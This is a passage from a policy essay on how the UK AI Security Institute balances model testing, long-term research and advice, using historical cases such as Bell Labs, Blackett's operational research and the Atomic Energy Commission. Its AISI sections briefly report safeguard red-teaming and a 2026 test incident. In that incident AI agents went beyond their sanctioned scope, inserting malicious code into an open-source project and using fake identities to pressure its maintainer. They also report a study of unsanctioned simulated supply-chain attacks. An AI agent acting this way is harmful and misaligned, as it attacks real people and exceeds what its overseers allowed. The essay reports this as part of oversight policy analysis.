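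AT&T could afford all this because it had no competitors. Pierce adds that a company providing a service has a steadier income than one selling products in a market. By the early 1980s the Labs had about 25,000 staff and a budget of $2 billion a year. The Labs could also wait a long time for results. Engineers there first sketched a cellular telephone network in the late 1940s and began testing one in Chicago in the late 1970s. In return for keeping its monopoly, AT&T accepted restrictions under a 1956 consent decree, which settled a federal antitrust suit. The decree confined the company to communications and made it license its patents cheaply. As a result, other companies built on Bell Labs' inventions.

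After AT&T's break-up, Bell Labs' staff, budget and remit shrank steadily, and what remains belongs to Nokia. AT&T kept its factories and long-distance lines at first, so the researchers did not immediately lose contact with operations. The bigger immediate loss was secure income. Contact with a network had given the researchers good problems, but they also needed funding to work on them for twenty or thirty years, and protection from more urgent work.

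Pierce, who had worked under Kelly and admired him, also doubted that the organisation would work without a strong leader. Research could drift away from the company's purpose, the rest of the company could ignore it, and the systems engineers could lose touch with both sides.

### Bellcomm and the Apollo programme

In 1962 NASA drew on the Bell System's skill in systems engineering. James Webb, the agency's administrator, wanted specialists at hand to help headquarters make technical decisions about Apollo. According to *Chariots for Apollo*, a history of the programme's spacecraft, Webb asked AT&T's president, Frederick Kappel, to form a group. The group became a small company, Bellcomm, which started work in March alongside NASA's headquarters engineers. One of the first subjects it studied was how the spacecraft should travel to the Moon.

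Bellcomm advised the director of the Apollo programme on whether the whole system, with parts from many contractors, could fly the planned missions. It also helped to settle well in advance what each mission was for and what equipment it would need. A 1972 Bell magazine article, quoted by AT&T (2019), said Bellcomm existed to "look over NASA's shoulder". Most of its first technical staff came from Bell Labs and Western Electric, and *Where on the Moon?* (Cappellari, 1972) records that it had 500 people at its peak in 1969.

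At least some of Bellcomm's advice resembled what NASA later did. In January 1968, three Bellcomm planners proposed a series of missions to fill what they saw as a gap in the schedule for exploring the Moon. *Filling a Gap* (2014), an article about the proposal, describes Apollo 12 as a near-twin of one of those missions. NASA might have made the same plan anyway, so the resemblance is only modest evidence of influence.

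Bellcomm is a closer parallel to a government AI adviser than Bell Labs is, because its job was to advise a public official. It did not build or fly the Apollo spacecraft. Its engineers had learned their trade on telephone systems and kept up with Apollo by working next to the people who ran it, which suggests that an adviser can get useful contact with operations without running them.

The roles of adviser and operator became harder to separate, though. Bellcomm came to support nearly all of NASA's advance planning for human space flight. From 1967 Robert Wagner headed Bellcomm's systems engineering centre and was also NASA's director of systems engineering for Apollo, according to Rutgers University's *Robert L. Wagner*. Someone with both jobs would sometimes have been checking his own work.

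AT&T dissolved Bellcomm less than three years after the first Moon landing. That was reasonable for a company with one client and one programme. A government that needs advice on AI for decades would need another way to keep people like Bellcomm's staff together between projects.

### Scientists and commanders in wartime Britain

The Telecommunications Research Establishment (TRE), Britain's main wartime laboratory for air force radar, kept in contact with its users through meetings known as "Sunday Soviets". In 1940 its head, A. P. Rowe, began inviting senior officers to spend Sundays with the scientists and engineers. Bournemouth University's *Radar Recollections* describes the meetings as very informal, with even the most junior staff free to suggest ideas. The officers who could approve an idea were in the room, so work on it could begin at once.

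Purbeck Radar, a local history site, credits the meetings with Gee, Oboe and H2S, three systems that helped bombers navigate and find their targets. It is hard to check how much of each began in an informal conversation. But the meetings clearly helped ideas reach a decision faster, and the scientists did not need to command anyone for that to happen.

Patrick Blackett, a physicist who had fought in the naval battle of Jutland in 1916, brought scientists into military headquarters. In 1941 he formed an operational research section at RAF Coastal Command, whose aircraft hunted German submarines. Operational research meant studying the fighting itself rather than designing weapons for it. The team included physicists, mathematicians, communications experts and biologists, according to Lancaster University.

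One of their best results concerned depth charges, which aircraft dropped on U-boats to explode at a set depth. A U-boat that saw an aircraft coming would dive, disappearing an average of 50 seconds before the aircraft arrived. Planners estimated how deep a boat could go in that time and set the charges for 100 to 150 feet. Few of these attacks did any damage, according to *Blackett's War*, McCue's review of a history of the same name.

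E. J. Williams, a physicist working with Blackett, realised that the average boat was the wrong target. A charge had to explode within about 20 feet of a submarine to destroy it, according to HistoryNet, which describes similar work by American scientists. In simplified form, an attack succeeds if

*h*² + (*s* − *d*)² ≤ 20²

where *h* is the horizontal aiming error, *s* is the depth at which the charge explodes and *d* is the depth of the boat, all in feet. Suppose that a boat moves at six knots. In 50 seconds it covers about 500 feet in a direction the aircrew cannot see. The depth setting might be right, but *h* is probably far too large.

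A boat that has dived late is easier to hit because the attacking crew knows where it is. But if it is 15 feet down, a charge set for 100 feet explodes 85 feet below it, and even perfect aim is useless. With a setting of 25 feet, the vertical gap is only 10 feet, which leaves room for an aiming error of about 17 feet. Williams therefore recommended giving up on the boats that had got away, setting the charges shallow and dropping them closer together.

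After the change to 25 feet, 7 per cent of attacks on submerged boats sank the target, up from 1 per cent, and 11 per cent only damaged it, down from 14. Crews also got better weapons and radar during these years, so the new setting may not explain the whole improvement. But American forces saw a similar improvement, a fivefold gain according to HistoryNet, when they changed their setting from 75 feet to 25.

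The old setting came from a sensible calculation. Someone had to compare that calculation with what happened in real attacks to see what was wrong with it, and Williams could do that because the section worked where the reports came in.

The work on convoys also began with operational records. Blackett's task was to measure how well ships and aircraft protected merchant convoys. In the data, convoys lost about the same number of ships whatever their size. If that number were three, 120 ships would lose twelve if they sailed in four convoys but only six if they sailed in two. The recommendation to use larger convoys contradicted naval doctrine, and Blackett did not finalise it until he had asked himself which size of convoy he would want his own children to sail in. The navy accepted it, and losses fell sharply.

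Nobody had asked Blackett how big a convoy should be, and he later observed that the analysts had found most of the really vital problems themselves. This qualifies the claim that users supply better problems, because the operational staff at Coastal Command and the Admiralty supplied the records in which the scientists found the problems.

Blackett thought analysts should sit close to commanders and see what they saw, but should only give advice, not orders. This kept analysts from judging their own decisions, but it also let commanders ignore their advice. Blackett's statistics showed that bombing the concrete pens where U-boats sheltered would achieve almost nothing, and he and Williams wanted the bombers to patrol the Bay of Biscay instead. Air Marshal John Slessor objected that scientists "must stick to their lasts". According to McCue, something close to the right policy came about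 only because the Americans insisted on how the air force and navy should use American-built aircraft. Good access to commanders had helped with depth charges and convoys, but it did not settle the services' argument over who got the bombers.

### How far the historical cases go

People chose to write about these cases because they are famous successes. Some laboratories must have sat next to a factory for decades and produced little of interest, but people have written fewer histories of them. A fair test would include them, along with laboratories that did well at a distance from any user.

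Other telephone companies offer a partial comparison. Their networks were also full of problems, but according to Gertner they did not put money into solid-state physics or the mathematics of communication as Bell Labs did. Contact with operations was evidently not enough without money and managers willing to spend it. The American operational research group under Philip Morse, which included Shockley, offers another partial comparison, because it postponed some of its contact. When officers showed the group a room full of reports on submarine attacks, its members asked to think first and spent a week working out a theory of how to search for a submarine. They turned to the data later and still produced useful work.

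Bell Labs also served an owner whose problems were not always the public's. The lab's managers saw no value in the Arpanet, the computer network that led to the internet. A laboratory that takes its problems from one network may be slow to see the value of a different one. Contact with customers did not prevent the failure of the Picturephone, a 1960s video telephone that was too clumsy and expensive for its time.

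Laboratories may be able to keep their contact with operations while getting most of their money from elsewhere. *Rebuild Corporate Research for a Stronger American Future* (Tsao, 2025) proposes about ten new laboratories, each inside a company that would supply practical problems. Government or philanthropy would pay roughly $100 million of each laboratory's $120 million annual budget. After ten years, reviewers would judge the laboratories on their contribution to public knowledge and renew only the best seven or eight. This is only a proposal, but if it were carried out, the results from a group of similar laboratories, with failures published, would be better evidence than another history of Bell Labs.

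The cases are reasonably good evidence that contact with operations helps research, but much weaker evidence that researchers should run operations themselves. Bell Labs kept basic research in its own unit, and neither Bellcomm nor Blackett ran the spacecraft or aircraft operations they studied. But in each case somebody with authority guaranteed the researchers' access to operations. AT&T owned the network, NASA wanted Bellcomm in its headquarters, and the British services opened their records. AISI has no such guarantee, because private companies own the models.

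### What AISI learns from testing models

Testing is the main way AISI's researchers get to see a model before release. According to the institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, this work is meant both to help governments understand the risks and to help developers strengthen their systems.

The most detailed account of such an effect is Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). Anthropic uses a system called Constitutional Classifiers to detect and block misuse of its Claude models. It gave the British and American institutes several early versions to attack, some of them before the release of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. The testers found several weaknesses, and Anthropic patched some of them individually. One attack worked across many kinds of harmful request and exposed a deeper problem, which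 led the company to redesign the structure of its safeguards.

The testers could do this partly because Anthropic gave them versions of the models with no safeguards, documents explaining how the defences worked, and the classifiers' scores during their attacks. With an unprotected model, a team can work out what a harmful answer looks like and then see which defences stop it. The two sides talked every day at critical times. Anthropic concluded that single tests were useful but that testers found more complex weaknesses when they kept working on the same system.

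OpenAI described a similar arrangement. In May 2025 AISI began attacking the company's safeguards against biological misuse, including those in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. The work was to continue beyond any particular launch. NIST (2025), the American standards agency that houses CAISI, said the joint tests had led both companies to make concrete security improvements.

The companies benefit from looking responsive, and NIST was reporting on its own centre's work, so none of these accounts is independent. Anthropic's redesign is still fairly convincing evidence, since a company gains little by inventing a flaw serious enough to require one. AISI's own measurements also suggest that some safeguards have improved. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compared two models released six months apart and found that, for certain kinds of malicious request, experts needed 40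 times as much effort to get past the later model's safeguards. The comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from AISI's tests.

It is harder to see how testing helped the AI Security Institute's research, because the institute seldom explains where its research questions come from. One likely example is its work on the limits that standard tests place on how much computing power an AI agent may use. In July 2026 the institute reported that raising the limit changed how capable the agents appeared, how difficult a task they could solve and how fast the best models seemed to be improving. People who run such tests regularly are well placed to notice this problem. It also matters for advice, because a minister who hears that abilities double every few months needs to know whether the testers' limits affect that figure.

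A serious accident gave AISI's researchers another problem. On 28 July 2026, its security team noticed unusual data leaving the research systems during a routine cyber test. AISI had set AI agents a security challenge, giving them access to the open internet and switching off some safety filters so that the test would resemble a real attack. AISI's *Incident Report* says that in 10 of 122 runs, about 8 per cent, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Staff contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

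AISI then paused its riskiest cyber tests. With help from the National Cyber Security Centre, it tightened control of internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran, and reconsidered how it designed them. After these changes, it resumed most of the paused tests around the start of October (AI Security Institute, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026).

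The accident also led the institute to study how often models do this. Researchers used Petri, a tool in which language models simulate the whole setting of a cyber test, so that an agent can attack an imaginary company without touching a real one. They tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release, with the filters that normally block such behaviour turned off. Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models, according to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). The institute published this result two months after the accident.

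The speed is impressive, and it probably helped that the people who had to fix the tests and the people who could study the behaviour worked in the same institute. But researchers elsewhere could also have learned about the problem from AISI's technical report on the accident. Most outsiders could not have tested Astra before release with its filters off, because they lacked AISI's access to the model. A separate research body could have had the same access if OpenAI had agreed.

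AISI's own access has limits. The New York Times reports that its researchers do not receive information about how the leading models are trained, although the institute claims on its careers page to have privileged access to companies' "development approaches". Both may be true if the companies share some methods and withhold the most valuable ones. These limits are becoming more important. The institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks now emerge earlier, during development. Researchers who first see a model shortly before its release will be too late to catch those risks as they emerge.

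Companies can also withdraw the access. AT&T's researchers could study the telephone network without another government's permission, but in September 2026 the White House asked the leading American developers to keep new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that it took 17 days to restore access.

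## How urgent work displaces long-term research

Testing is how AISI's researchers get access to new models, but it also takes up their time. A pre-deployment test is tied to a release date, and someone senior is usually waiting for the result. A study of whether a safety method will work on future models has neither pressure, so it is easier to put off when the same people do both. Putting it off for a month does no visible harm, but the next month may bring another test and delay the study again.

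### Why measurable work wins

Economists have a standard account of how this happens. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models a worker who divides attention between several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure well. One example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores, which opponents feared would lead teachers to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing for the basic skills tested. The model supports the opponents, because it implies that a flat salary can be the best contract even when the employer can measure one part of the job well.

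A simplified version has two tasks. A researcher spends time *t*₁ on testing and *t*₂ on long-term research, and earns a reward of *a*₁ or *a*₂ for each unit of time. Effort has a cost *C* that depends only on the total, so an hour of one task is as tiring as an hour of the other. The researcher's pay-off is

*a*₁*t*₁ + *a*₂*t*₂ − *C*(*t*₁ + *t*₂)

If the reward for testing, *a*₁, is larger than the reward for research, *a*₂, an hour of testing pays more than an hour of research, so the researcher stops doing research. The employer could raise *a*₂ to match, but when research is hard to measure, the reward for it depends largely on luck, and people who dislike risk want compensation for that. In the model, this costs the employer ½*ra*₂²*σ*₂², where *r* is the researcher's dislike of risk and *σ*₂² is the variance of the measurement error. When the error is very large, the employer can afford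 almost no reward for research. An employer who needs both tasks done may then do best to offer little reward for testing too.

The alternative is to split the work into separate jobs. Holmstrom and Milgrom also modelled how to divide many tasks between two identical workers. In their model, the best arrangement makes one person responsible for each task and puts the easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in the other. The employer can then strongly reward performance on the measured tasks without drawing effort away from the others.

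This is a good argument for separating testers from researchers, but Holmstrom and Milgrom deliberately excluded any benefit from having one person do two related tasks. That benefit is the main argument against separation and the usual reason for putting researchers close to operations. They also warn that some tasks cannot be separated. A factory worker paid by the piece can always work faster and take less care, and testers can do the same, because a count of completed tests does not show how hard they tried to break the models.

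People in a government institute work for ministers' attention and next year's budget as well as for their pay, so the fixed salaries most civil servants earn don't necessarily remove the distortion. In October 2025, a minister answered a parliamentary question about how compulsory testing before release would affect the risk to the public. According to Hansard, the minister said that AISI had tested over 30 models and found a clear upward trend in their capabilities. The number of models tested is easy to report to Parliament, but progress in understanding why models behave as they do would be much harder to quantify.

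Research can lose out even when incentives are sound. *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (March, 1991) distinguishes exploration, the search for new possibilities, from exploitation, the use and refinement of what an organisation already knows. Basic research is one of March's examples of exploration. Its results are less certain than those of product development, take longer to arrive and are more widely spread. An organisation that learns from experience therefore gets its quickest and clearest feedback from exploitation. It gets better at what it already does, which makes doing more of it look attractive, and the cycle repeats. March thought this learning was effective in the short run but potentially self-destructive in the long run. He also thought that too much exploration would leave an organisation with many undeveloped ideas and no particular skill.

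March illustrated part of the problem by simulating an organisation of 50 people who held beliefs about 30 features of the world. They learned from the organisation's official beliefs, which gradually changed to match those of the members who knew more. When members adopted the official beliefs quickly, everyone soon agreed, and learning stopped while some of the shared beliefs were still wrong. The organisation ended up knowing more when its members were slow to conform.

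The simulation used no data from real organisations, but it does suggest a drawback of a busy testing timetable. New recruits contribute most to the timetable once they have learned to run the standard test in the standard way. If they were instead given a few months to think about the test, they might notice something wrong with it.

### A worked example

Testing can quickly fill an institute's year. Suppose an institute has 100 researchers who each work 46 weeks a year, for a total of 4,600 person-weeks. If each model test takes ten people four weeks, or 40 person-weeks, and the researchers share the tests equally, 115 tests would take up all their time.

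| Tests a year | Person-weeks | Share of capacity | Tests per researcher | Weeks left per researcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 600 | 13% | 1.5 | 40 |
| 30 | 1,200 | 26% | 3 | 34 |
| 60 | 2,400 | 52% | 6 | 22 |
| 100 | 4,000 | 87% | 10 | 6 |

With thirty tests, the institute still has almost three quarters of its time for other work, but the interruptions may matter more than the total time the tests take. Three tests at unpredictable dates divide a researcher's other 34 weeks into stretches of eight or nine weeks on average, which is long enough for a small experiment but short for a difficult problem. With a hundred tests, a researcher has six weeks left, split into periods of a few days.

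The institute could instead give the thirty tests to a permanent team of about 26 people. The institute would do the same amount of testing, and the other 74 researchers could work without interruption. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model supports this split, and it works well if companies release their models evenly through the year. If five models arrive in the same month, the tests need 50 people, so the team must fall behind or borrow 24 researchers from the other 74.

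The example depends on how much work each test takes. If each took twice as much, sixty tests would need more time than the whole institute has.

### Haldane, Rothschild and the health department

British governments have spent a century trying to decide how much control departments should have over research, and they have tried quite different answers.

In 1918 a British committee led by Lord Haldane reported on the machinery of government. It thought that departments did too little inquiry before making policy, and that senior officials needed more time for it. The committee wanted research of general use to go to bodies outside the control of the departments that might use it, though departments could still supervise research for their own purposes. Its model was the existing Medical Research Committee, which became the Medical Research Council (MRC) in 1920.

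Lord Rothschild was a zoologist who had run research at Shell and then headed the Cabinet Office's policy review staff. In his 1971 report on government research and development, he argued that all applied research should have a customer, usually a department, which would say what it wanted. Then "the contractor does it (if he can); and the customer pays". Rothschild left basic research to the research councils. He also proposed that customers pay a surcharge, averaging about 10 per cent, so that laboratories could do some work of their own choosing.

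The government adopted the customer rule in 1972 and moved about a quarter of the MRC's budget to the health departments so that they could commission medical research. This gave reason to expect that urgent work would displace long-term research, because part of a laboratory's income now depended on what officials with immediate problems wanted.

In *Government and Research* (1983), Maurice Kogan and Mary Henkel examined how the Department of Health and Social Security tried to act as a customer for research. They found that officials often could not say what research they needed without scientists' help. Officials also had little time for the task and tended to move to other posts. Commissioning worked better as a long collaboration in which officials and scientists shaped the questions together, and research units needed stable funding to keep good staff.

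Medical research was the hardest case. The department had money for biomedical research but few people who could judge which projects to fund, and the Medical Research Council (MRC) was already doing much of the research that a well-informed department would have commissioned. In 1981 the money went back to the MRC. The department continued to commission research on health services, where its officials had more questions of their own.

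The health department's experience therefore suggests that a department without scientists makes a weak customer, which supports giving ministers some in-house expertise. It is poor evidence that customers overwhelm researchers with urgent requests. Agricultural laboratories depended more heavily on one ministry, which exposed them to its budget as well as its deadlines. In the late 1980s, that ministry decided to stop paying for "near-market" research because it thought industry should fund it, and the laboratories had to cut staff.

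### Dstl and QinetiQ

Defence laboratories had a customer that knew what it wanted. The wartime radar laboratory that held the Sunday Soviets moved to Malvern in 1942. Its successors did long-term research as well as solving problems for the armed forces. They helped develop the liquid crystals used in flat displays, and the aircraft establishment at Farnborough developed carbon fibre. The Ministry of Defence began merging its laboratories in 1991, and by 1995 most of them, along with its test ranges, were part of the Defence Evaluation and Research Agency (DERA).

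In July 2001 the government split DERA in two. About three quarters of its roughly 12,000 staff went to QinetiQ, a company the government intended to sell. The rest formed the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), which remained part of the ministry.

The government's reasons were mainly commercial. Defence research budgets had fallen since the Cold War, and civilian industry now led in many of the relevant technologies. Ministers thought a private company could raise capital and find new customers for DERA's inventions. They had first considered selling almost the whole agency, but American officials worried about the secrets they shared with it. Dstl therefore kept chemical and biological defence, other sensitive research and much of the analysis the ministry needed for impartial advice.

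Dstl combined advice with research, and both could be urgent, as when its scientists supported British forces in Iraq and Afghanistan. QinetiQ took much of the remaining research but also the routine testing, so the split did not separate urgent work from long-term work. In 2003 QinetiQ won a 25-year contract, worth up to £5.6 billion, to run the ministry's test ranges. The ministry had handed its largest testing operation to a contractor while keeping its advisers and some of their laboratories, and a government with an AI institute could do the same.

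The National Audit Office found in *The Privatisation of QinetiQ* (2007) that the sale had brought taxpayers a good return but could have brought them tens of millions of pounds more. The ministry had weakened its bargaining position by choosing a preferred bidder, the American investment firm Carlyle, before settling the contract for the ranges. QinetiQ's ten most senior managers had invested about £540,000 of their own money in shares that were worth roughly £107 million when the company floated in 2006. The auditors thought this was more than the managers had needed as an incentive.

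Those findings are mostly about the price. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave's inquiry into the loss of an RAF Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006, in which 14 people died, is a better source on the quality of advice. The ministry had hired QinetiQ as an independent adviser on the aircraft's safety case, the document meant to show that it was safe to fly. Haddon-Cave concluded that QinetiQ had failed to do this job properly. The ministry had not noticed that the technical advice it was paying for was poor. Haddon-Cave also blamed the manufacturer, BAE Systems, and officials in the ministry, and a single case cannot show that government scientists would have done better.

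### The testing load at AI bodies

AISI's testing load looks moderate next to the busier rows of the invented example. TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) reported that AISI had tested 16 models by January 2025, at least three of them before their public launch. Nine months later, the minister gave a total of more than 30. That is about 15 models a year since November 2023, and AISI now has more than 100 technical staff. If each test took 40 person-weeks, testing would use roughly 13 per cent of their time.

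The true share is probably higher. DSIT's last annual report still gave the same total, so the public count may be well out of date. The AI Security Institute (AISI) also tests models after release as well as before, and one model may need several tests. Not every researcher can work on every test. AISI lists seven areas of research, including cyber misuse, alignment and societal resilience. If 100 people were split evenly, each area would have about fourteen. A cyber test that needed ten specialists would use only a tenth of the 100 people but most of the cyber team.

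Some urgent work cannot be planned, such as the clean-up after the July 2026 accident. *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) reports that AI agents tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and created fake online identities to put pressure on its maintainer. The accident did lead to useful research, but that research was on the problem that had just occurred.

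The American centre has far fewer people for a similar number of tests. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, according to ExecutiveGov, or about 16 a year since its founding. It had around a dozen staff in 2024, the most recent year with a figure. Twelve people have 552 person-weeks a year, enough for fewer than 14 tests of the size in the example even if they did nothing else. So the centre's evaluations must be smaller than the one in the example, or its staff must have grown.

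Its workload is growing too. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reported that the centre had signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to its existing ones with Anthropic and OpenAI. The new agreements cover testing before release, further assessment afterwards and related research. The centre has about $10 million a year and five companies' release dates to meet, so the research would be the easiest of these to postpone.

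By November 2026 the centre had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News. Staff had left, one director had lasted only days and the next only months, and officials had recently asked the centre to report informally to a White House office. These are more likely explanations than urgent work displacing long-term research. The centre had also stopped publishing reports on how safely particular AI systems performed, which are urgent work, so a shortage of time for long-term research would not explain why they stopped.

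The AI Security Institute (AISI) still studies long-term questions. In May 2026 it published a report on whether AI systems will become harder to oversee and how today's oversight could break down. In the same month it agreed to work with Microsoft on testing dangerous capabilities and safeguards, and on making society more resilient to AI. The oversight report shows that staff still found time for research with no immediate user, but one report is not enough to judge how much time they had.

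When Cavanaugh and Camilleri warned against overstretching AISI's technical staff, they were mainly concerned about new roles, such as leading the public sector's adoption of AI. They did not blame testing for crowding out research, but they did say that less emphasis on testing before release would free up capacity. They proposed that AISI use this capacity to help British testing firms establish themselves, advise on requirements for testing AI in critical infrastructure, and develop an ambitious research agenda, perhaps on ways to identify AI agents and trace their actions.

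That is a lot to ask of staff who might already be overstretched, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri would have AISI share the research with the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk projects and doesn't have to test new models every month. DSIT also budgeted five times as much for ARIA as for AISI over the four years from 2026–27 (£1.2 billion compared with £240 million). AISI's budget works out at £60 million a year, slightly below the £66 million that the institute gives as its annual funding. Until the Treasury promised more in October, AISI was therefore due to have a roughly constant budget while it expected models to keep improving.

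### Protected budgets and automated tests

People who want to keep the missions together can answer that a combined body can keep urgent work from taking over by reserving money for long-term research and automating the testing.

Theory offers some support for reserving money for research. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, an employer who cannot reward a task directly can still encourage it by limiting the tasks that compete with it. Rothschild's surcharge attempted something similar, and the Ministry of Defence later tried a larger version. In 2012 it promised to spend at least 1.2 per cent of the defence budget on science and technology, and the government repeated the promise in 2015. Such a promise makes it harder to cut research to pay for equipment, but officials can still spend the reserved money on whichever scientific problem is most pressing.

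An AI institute is likely to run short of specialists before it runs short of money. Even with a full research budget, it may have only one cyber team when an important model needs testing. Protecting long-term research would therefore require reserving staff for it. Suppose an institute with 100 researchers promised 34 of them that they would never be called away to test models. The other 66 could carry out about 75 tests a year. If companies released 100 models that year, the institute would have to leave a quarter of them untested or break its promise. The protection would work only if the director could tell a minister that a model had to wait.

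Urgent work is less likely to displace long-term research when AISI gives grants to outside researchers, because it cannot easily move a university team onto an urgent test. But those researchers have less contact with the testing and with ministers.

Another way to ease the problem is to use automation to reduce the staff time each test takes. Suppose that 30 of the 40 person-weeks in a test are routine work and the other ten go on designing the test, interpreting the results and explaining them. If software took over nine tenths of the routine work, a test would need only 13 person-weeks. A hundred tests would then use 28 per cent of the institute's time, about as much as thirty tests did before. Some of this saving is probably realistic, since AISI's red team already uses an algorithm to send a chatbot thousands of prompts.

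The time saved may well be smaller in practice. AISI found that limits on computing power affect how capable a model appears, and MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) quotes the institute's conclusion that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive". The expense is computing power rather than staff, and AISI has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing facilities. But long tests with capable agents also need supervision, as the July accident showed. Ministers might also ask for more tests if each one took less staff time. If they asked for 300 a year, the invented institute would again spend 85 per cent of its time on testing.

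Automation also helps least with abilities that nobody has tested before, because someone has to work out what to measure before software can measure it repeatedly. Most of the ten person-weeks that remain in each test go to this kind of work. It requires the institute's most experienced researchers, who are also the best qualified to lead its long-term research.

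## Conflicts between missions inside one body

A *mission conflict* arises when doing one assigned task well gives a body reason to do another badly. More staff or better software could let AISI test every important model and still have time for long-term research, but neither would resolve a mission conflict. Suppose a ministry must both increase coal production and inspect the mines for safety. A strict inspector slows production, and hiring more inspectors makes the conflict worse because they will find more reasons to stop work.

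A mission conflict also differs from a personal conflict of interest, such as an inspector's shares in a mining company. The ministry can tell that inspector to sell the shares or send a different inspector. Changing the staff wouldn't resolve a mission conflict, because honest replacements would have the same two instructions.

The argument for splitting a ministry responsible for both production and safety is that the two sometimes require opposite decisions. Officials settle these conflicts in private, so outsiders see the decision but not what the inspectors wanted. Over the years, officials tend to favour the same mission, and the other weakens. The argument is less strong if the two missions rarely conflict, if the ministry has to publish its reasons, or if someone powerful protects the weaker mission.

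### Why one mission tends to lose

In *Too Many Things to Do* (2009), the legal scholar Biber applied Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of workers with several tasks to government agencies. Biber argued that an agency will neglect a goal that is hard to measure and that gets in the way of its main goal. The US Forest Service, for example, has to supply timber and protect wildlife. Timber is much easier to count than rare animals, which are hard even to find, and protecting those animals often means cutting down fewer trees. Some observers have accused the service of putting timber first.

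An agency can neglect one of its goals even if no industry has captured it and its staff want everything that Congress wants. Congress rewards the results it can see, so the staff have a reason to concentrate on those. The agency could correct this by finding better ways to measure the neglected goal. Foresters may have little interest in better ways to count owls, for example, and Biber thinks that an agency's history and its staff's professional loyalties often hinder such work.

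The theory is much less worrying when goals help each other. AISI's tests give its advisers better information and its researchers new problems, so doing one kind of work well doesn't usually give staff a reason to do another badly, although all three compete for time. The danger is greater for a body that judges AI systems and also has a stake in people using them.

Biber doubts that an agency with conflicting goals can always be split, because the goals may concern the same piece of land. An alternative is to let a second agency comment on the first one's decisions or block them. Federal agencies must consult the Fish and Wildlife Service about actions that might drive an endangered species to extinction, and citizens can sue to enforce this requirement. This arrangement protects the weaker goal but leads to delay and litigation. Conflicting missions can also be separated within one organisation,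 but *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance*, a study of American agencies, warns that staff may then neglect some goals or fail to coordinate.

Separation might also give decision-makers better evidence. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) models why a decision-maker might learn more from two partisans than from one neutral investigator. In a simplified version, a minister can leave a policy alone or change it in either of two opposite directions. Looking for evidence for one change takes effort *K* and succeeds with probability *x*. If evidence turns up for both changes, it cancels out and the minister leaves the policy alone.

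The minister can't see how hard anyone looked, so rewards have to depend on the decision. A reward for changing nothing would pay people to do nothing. The investigator therefore gets a reward *w* only if the policy changes, which happens with probability 2*x*(1 − *x*) after a search on both sides and with probability *x* after a search on one. It is worth searching both sides only if

2*x*(1 − *x*)*w* − 2*K* ≥ *xw* − *K*, which means *w* ≥ *K* / [*x*(1 − 2*x*)]

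Now suppose two advocates search one side each, and each gets a reward only if their own side wins. Each will do the work if *w* ≥ *K* / [*x*(1 − *x*)], which is less than the neutral investigator needs. If *x* is 0.3 and *K* is 1, the neutral investigator needs a reward of about 8.3 and on average earns 3.5 for effort costing 2. The advocates need about 4.8 each and on average earn 2 between them. If *x* is a half or more, no reward will persuade the neutral investigator to search both sides, because the second discovery is too likely to cancel the first.

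The neutral investigator in this model has a reason to stop looking, even though it is unbiased. The model leaves out that real officials also care about their reputation for thoroughness. Advocates, meanwhile, have a reason to hide whatever hurts their side. Two advocates are therefore an improvement only if each can find what the other is hiding, so a separate agency without its own experts or laboratories would add little.

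### The Atomic Energy Commission

The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) is the standard example of a mission conflict. Under a 1954 law, it had to encourage companies to build nuclear power stations and also make sure the stations were safe. In 1961 the AEC put its regulatory staff under a separate director, but the same commissioners remained in charge of both missions.

The best-known dispute was about emergency cooling. A reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after the reactor shuts down. If a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, an emergency system has to flood the core before the fuel melts. By the late 1960s, companies were building reactors so large that engineers no longer trusted the surrounding building to contain a melted core, which made safety depend heavily on the emergency system.

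In late 1970 and early 1971, engineers at the AEC's test site in Idaho simulated a broken pipe in a small model of a reactor. Most of the emergency water escaped through the break without reaching the core. The model differed too much from a commercial reactor to show that real emergency cooling systems would fail, but nobody had shown that they would work either. In June 1971 the AEC issued interim safety criteria that let it keep licensing reactors.

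The Union of Concerned Scientists, a Massachusetts group of critics, challenged the criteria. *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission* (2019) describes how a few of the group's members petitioned for a public hearing on the Pilgrim reactor. The AEC let objectors take part only as full parties to the case, which could mean months of work, so the scientists recruited a young economist called Ford to organise the work. Similar objections elsewhere led the AEC to hold a national hearing on the criteria from January 1972 to July 1973.

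Some of the most damaging evidence at the hearing came from the AEC's own laboratories, whose scientists shared some of the critics' doubts but avoided their more alarming language. Part of the trouble was that the AEC's reactor development division controlled the money for safety research, and its main interest was a new type of reactor, the breeder. The regulators could ask for more research on ordinary reactors but could not fund it. In 1973 a new chairman, Dixy Lee Ray, moved safety research into its own division. That December the AEC issued stricter cooling requirements, which included lowering the maximum permitted temperature of the metal around the fuel from 2,300 to 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit.

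The official historians Walker and Wellock (2010), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, criticise the AEC for acting hastily to protect public confidence and avoid licensing delays instead of admitting how much it did not know. This fits the theory of mission conflict well. But the AEC's own engineers had found the problem, so having both missions affected what the AEC did with the research and did not stop it. The critics were able to act as the second advocate in Dewatripont and Tirole's model because the law let them question witnesses who had worked on the tests.

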